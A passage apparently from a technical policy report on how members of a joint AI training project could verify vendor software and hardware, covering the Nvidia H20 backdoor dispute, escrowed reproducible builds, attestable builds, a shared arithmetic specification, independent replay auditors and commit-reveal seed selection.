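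The regulator's statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, cited American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to include location tracking. It also cited unnamed American AI experts, who had supposedly revealed that NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. The statement contained no measurements, code or description of a backdoor in the H20.

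NVIDIA's chief security officer responded in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, claiming that the company's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" and arguing against the proposals to require such controls. This post too offers no technical evidence that an outsider could check.

In August 2025 Chinese authorities urged companies to avoid Nvidia's H20 chip, especially for government or national security work, according to unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

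The accusation was about tracking and shutdown functions in the chips, not the arithmetic of cuBLAS or any other library. Comparing a kernel's results with a reference would not reveal a dormant shutdown function. A joint project could easily face a similar dispute, in which a member accuses the vendor's home state, the vendor denies everything, and the two have not agreed what evidence would settle the matter. The American proposals gave China reason for suspicion even if the H20 was clean, because they showed that lawmakers in the vendor's home country wanted such functions.

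### Building from a deposited copy

Under an *escrow* arrangement, a vendor deposits its source code with a custodian that all parties accept. Companies commonly use escrow to protect customers if a supplier goes bankrupt. A joint project could use it to build the closed parts of the training software:

1. The vendor deposits the complete source code for one version, along with the build tools and instructions.
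2. Engineers from several members bring computers that they bought separately into the custodian's building.
3. Each team builds the software and commits to the hash of its result, as for any reproducible build.
4. If the hashes match, every cluster installs only files with that hash, and the source code stays in the building.

Access to the source code for ptxas would close the largest gap that outsiders face. The members could rebuild ptxas, use diverse double-compiling to test the compiler that built it, and search its code for backdoors. NVIDIA would have to agree, and the members would have to repeat the procedure for every version they wanted to use.

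The builds may not match at first. *An Experience Report on Producing Verifiable Builds for Large-Scale Commercial Systems* (Shi, Wen and colleagues, 2021) traces such differences to the build environment, the build tools and the software itself. The pilot with Huawei had problems with at least the first two. The members should therefore ask the vendor for a repeatable build before they set a date for training.

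Joint builds protect against intruders at the vendor as well as the vendor itself. In the 2020 SolarWinds attack, attackers broke into the company's build server and added code to updates for its network management software. *Attestable builds* (2025) notes that the source code repository showed no changes, and that only a forensic inspection of the build machines revealed the attack. A separate build from the same source would have differed from the shipped update.

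*Attestable builds* proposes compiling software inside a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a processor that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to alter. The processor can sign a statement of which source code produced which file. The vendor could then prove that a file came from particular source code without giving that code to anyone, though nobody else would have read it. The members would also have to trust the processor's maker, which is also subject to some state's law. They could reduce this risk by requiring matching builds on protected processors from makers in different countries.

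A vendor could cheat by depositing incomplete source code, but the build would then fail or produce a different file. Joint builds can't expose a backdoor in the source code itself. An engineer from one of the members might also copy valuable code or memorise a security hole, which would be much harder to notice than an incomplete deposit.

### Agreeing on the arithmetic instead

The members don't need the vendor's source code if they agree on exactly what the software should compute. They would publish a specification covering the order of additions, number formats, rounding, random numbers and every other choice that affects the output bits. Each state could then write its own implementation and demand identical results.

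The specification can describe existing kernels or define new ones. Outsiders can work out the order of addition in existing kernels, as Yang and colleagues showed for cuBLAS. Describing existing kernels would let the project keep most of its speed, but it would need a new specification for each type of chip, and perhaps for each library version. Defining new kernels that add in the same order on all chips makes checking simpler but can make training several times slower, as it did for Open-1B.

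Whoever drafts the specification has a chance to cheat. Suppose one member proposes rounding every result towards zero, on the grounds that this is simpler. All the implementations would then contain the same bias, and every replay would match. Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator suspected of containing a backdoor, is a warning because the US standards agency had published it as a standard. Before approving the specification, each member should compare its results with higher-precision arithmetic on matrices from a trial run, and average the signed errors.

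Gaps in the specification are a more ordinary problem. If it doesn't define how to handle a tie between two attention scores, for example, two implementations written in good faith could produce different outputs. The members can publish test inputs with the exact output bits expected for each, and add a test whenever they settle a disagreement.

### Separate auditors with their own code

In this arrangement, each member sends auditors who replay steps of the training run with software from their own country. They might use ordinary processors, or chips from a rival vendor, so that the replay doesn't depend on ptxas. Each auditor picks steps independently and reveals the choice only after the project has committed to its hashes.

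The auditors need the weights and training data for the steps they replay. If some members are not entitled to copies, the auditors can work in a shared building and take out only a short report of which hashes matched. The host will want to read the replay software before it runs, since it could be used to smuggle out weights, and the auditors will want to be sure that the host hasn't altered it. The two sides can meet both needs by building the software together from source code that each has read.

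An auditor helping the attacker can report a match where there was none. Using several independent auditors makes this much less effective. Suppose five auditors, two of them dishonest, each replay 300 random steps of a run like Open-1B. The three honest auditors would all miss tampering in 1% of the steps only about once in 8,000 attempts. If the attacker had tampered with just 100 steps, the three would still have about a 67% chance of finding at least one, compared with 31% for a single honest auditor.

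An auditor could also report a mismatch that doesn't exist, perhaps to delay the project. The members should require anyone who reports a mismatch to identify the step and operation and hand over the inputs. A procedure like Verde's can narrow the dispute to a single operation. If that operation is a matrix product, the members can examine just one disputed entry, which is a sum of perhaps 4,096 products. Under an agreed specification, every delegation can compute that sum on a laptop with a few lines of its own code.

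Proposals for verifying agreements on AI development also often rely on replay. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips record snapshots of a model's weights during training, so that inspectors could later check the developer's account of how it trained the model. The proposal depends on the chips' firmware recording the snapshots accurately. It is designed to catch developers who break agreed rules on training, not vendors who tamper with the kernels. A replay that used the developer's own library would miss such tampering.

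### Dividing the work

At least two members who are unlikely to cooperate with each other should check each part of the software, such as the compiler or the kernel library, and each should report to all the other members at the same time. If only one member checked the compiler, it could keep any weakness it found secret.

| Arrangement | Who could cheat | How it would show | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
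| supervised viewing | vendor, by showing code it doesn't ship | only if inspectors can build the code and compare | limited time with the code |
| escrow with joint builds | vendor, by depositing incomplete or malicious code | failed or different build; malicious code only by reading | vendor's consent, repeated for each version |
| public specification | drafter, by including a biased rule | signed comparison with more precise arithmetic | slower training, or a specification for each chip |
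| separate auditors | auditor, by hiding or inventing a mismatch | other auditors' replays | several teams, and access to weights and data |

A project could begin with separate auditors, because they need only the software the vendor already sells. A specification would make their results much easier to interpret, since they could then require the results to match bit for bit. Escrow would take longer to negotiate, and is worth it mainly for ptxas and the driver, because every NVIDIA kernel depends on them.

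The members also have to choose the run's random seed together. Each member chooses a secret random number and publishes its hash. Once all the hashes are public, the members reveal their numbers, check them against the hashes, and combine them into the seed. If at least one member chose at random and kept its number secret until the reveal, nobody can steer the seed by choosing a particular number.

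The last member to reveal its number can still cheat, because it can calculate the seed before anyone else and refuse to reveal its number if it dislikes the result. The refusal would be obvious, but a new draw would give that member another chance at a seed it prefers. To prevent this, the members can agree beforehand to exclude any member that refuses from the next draw.
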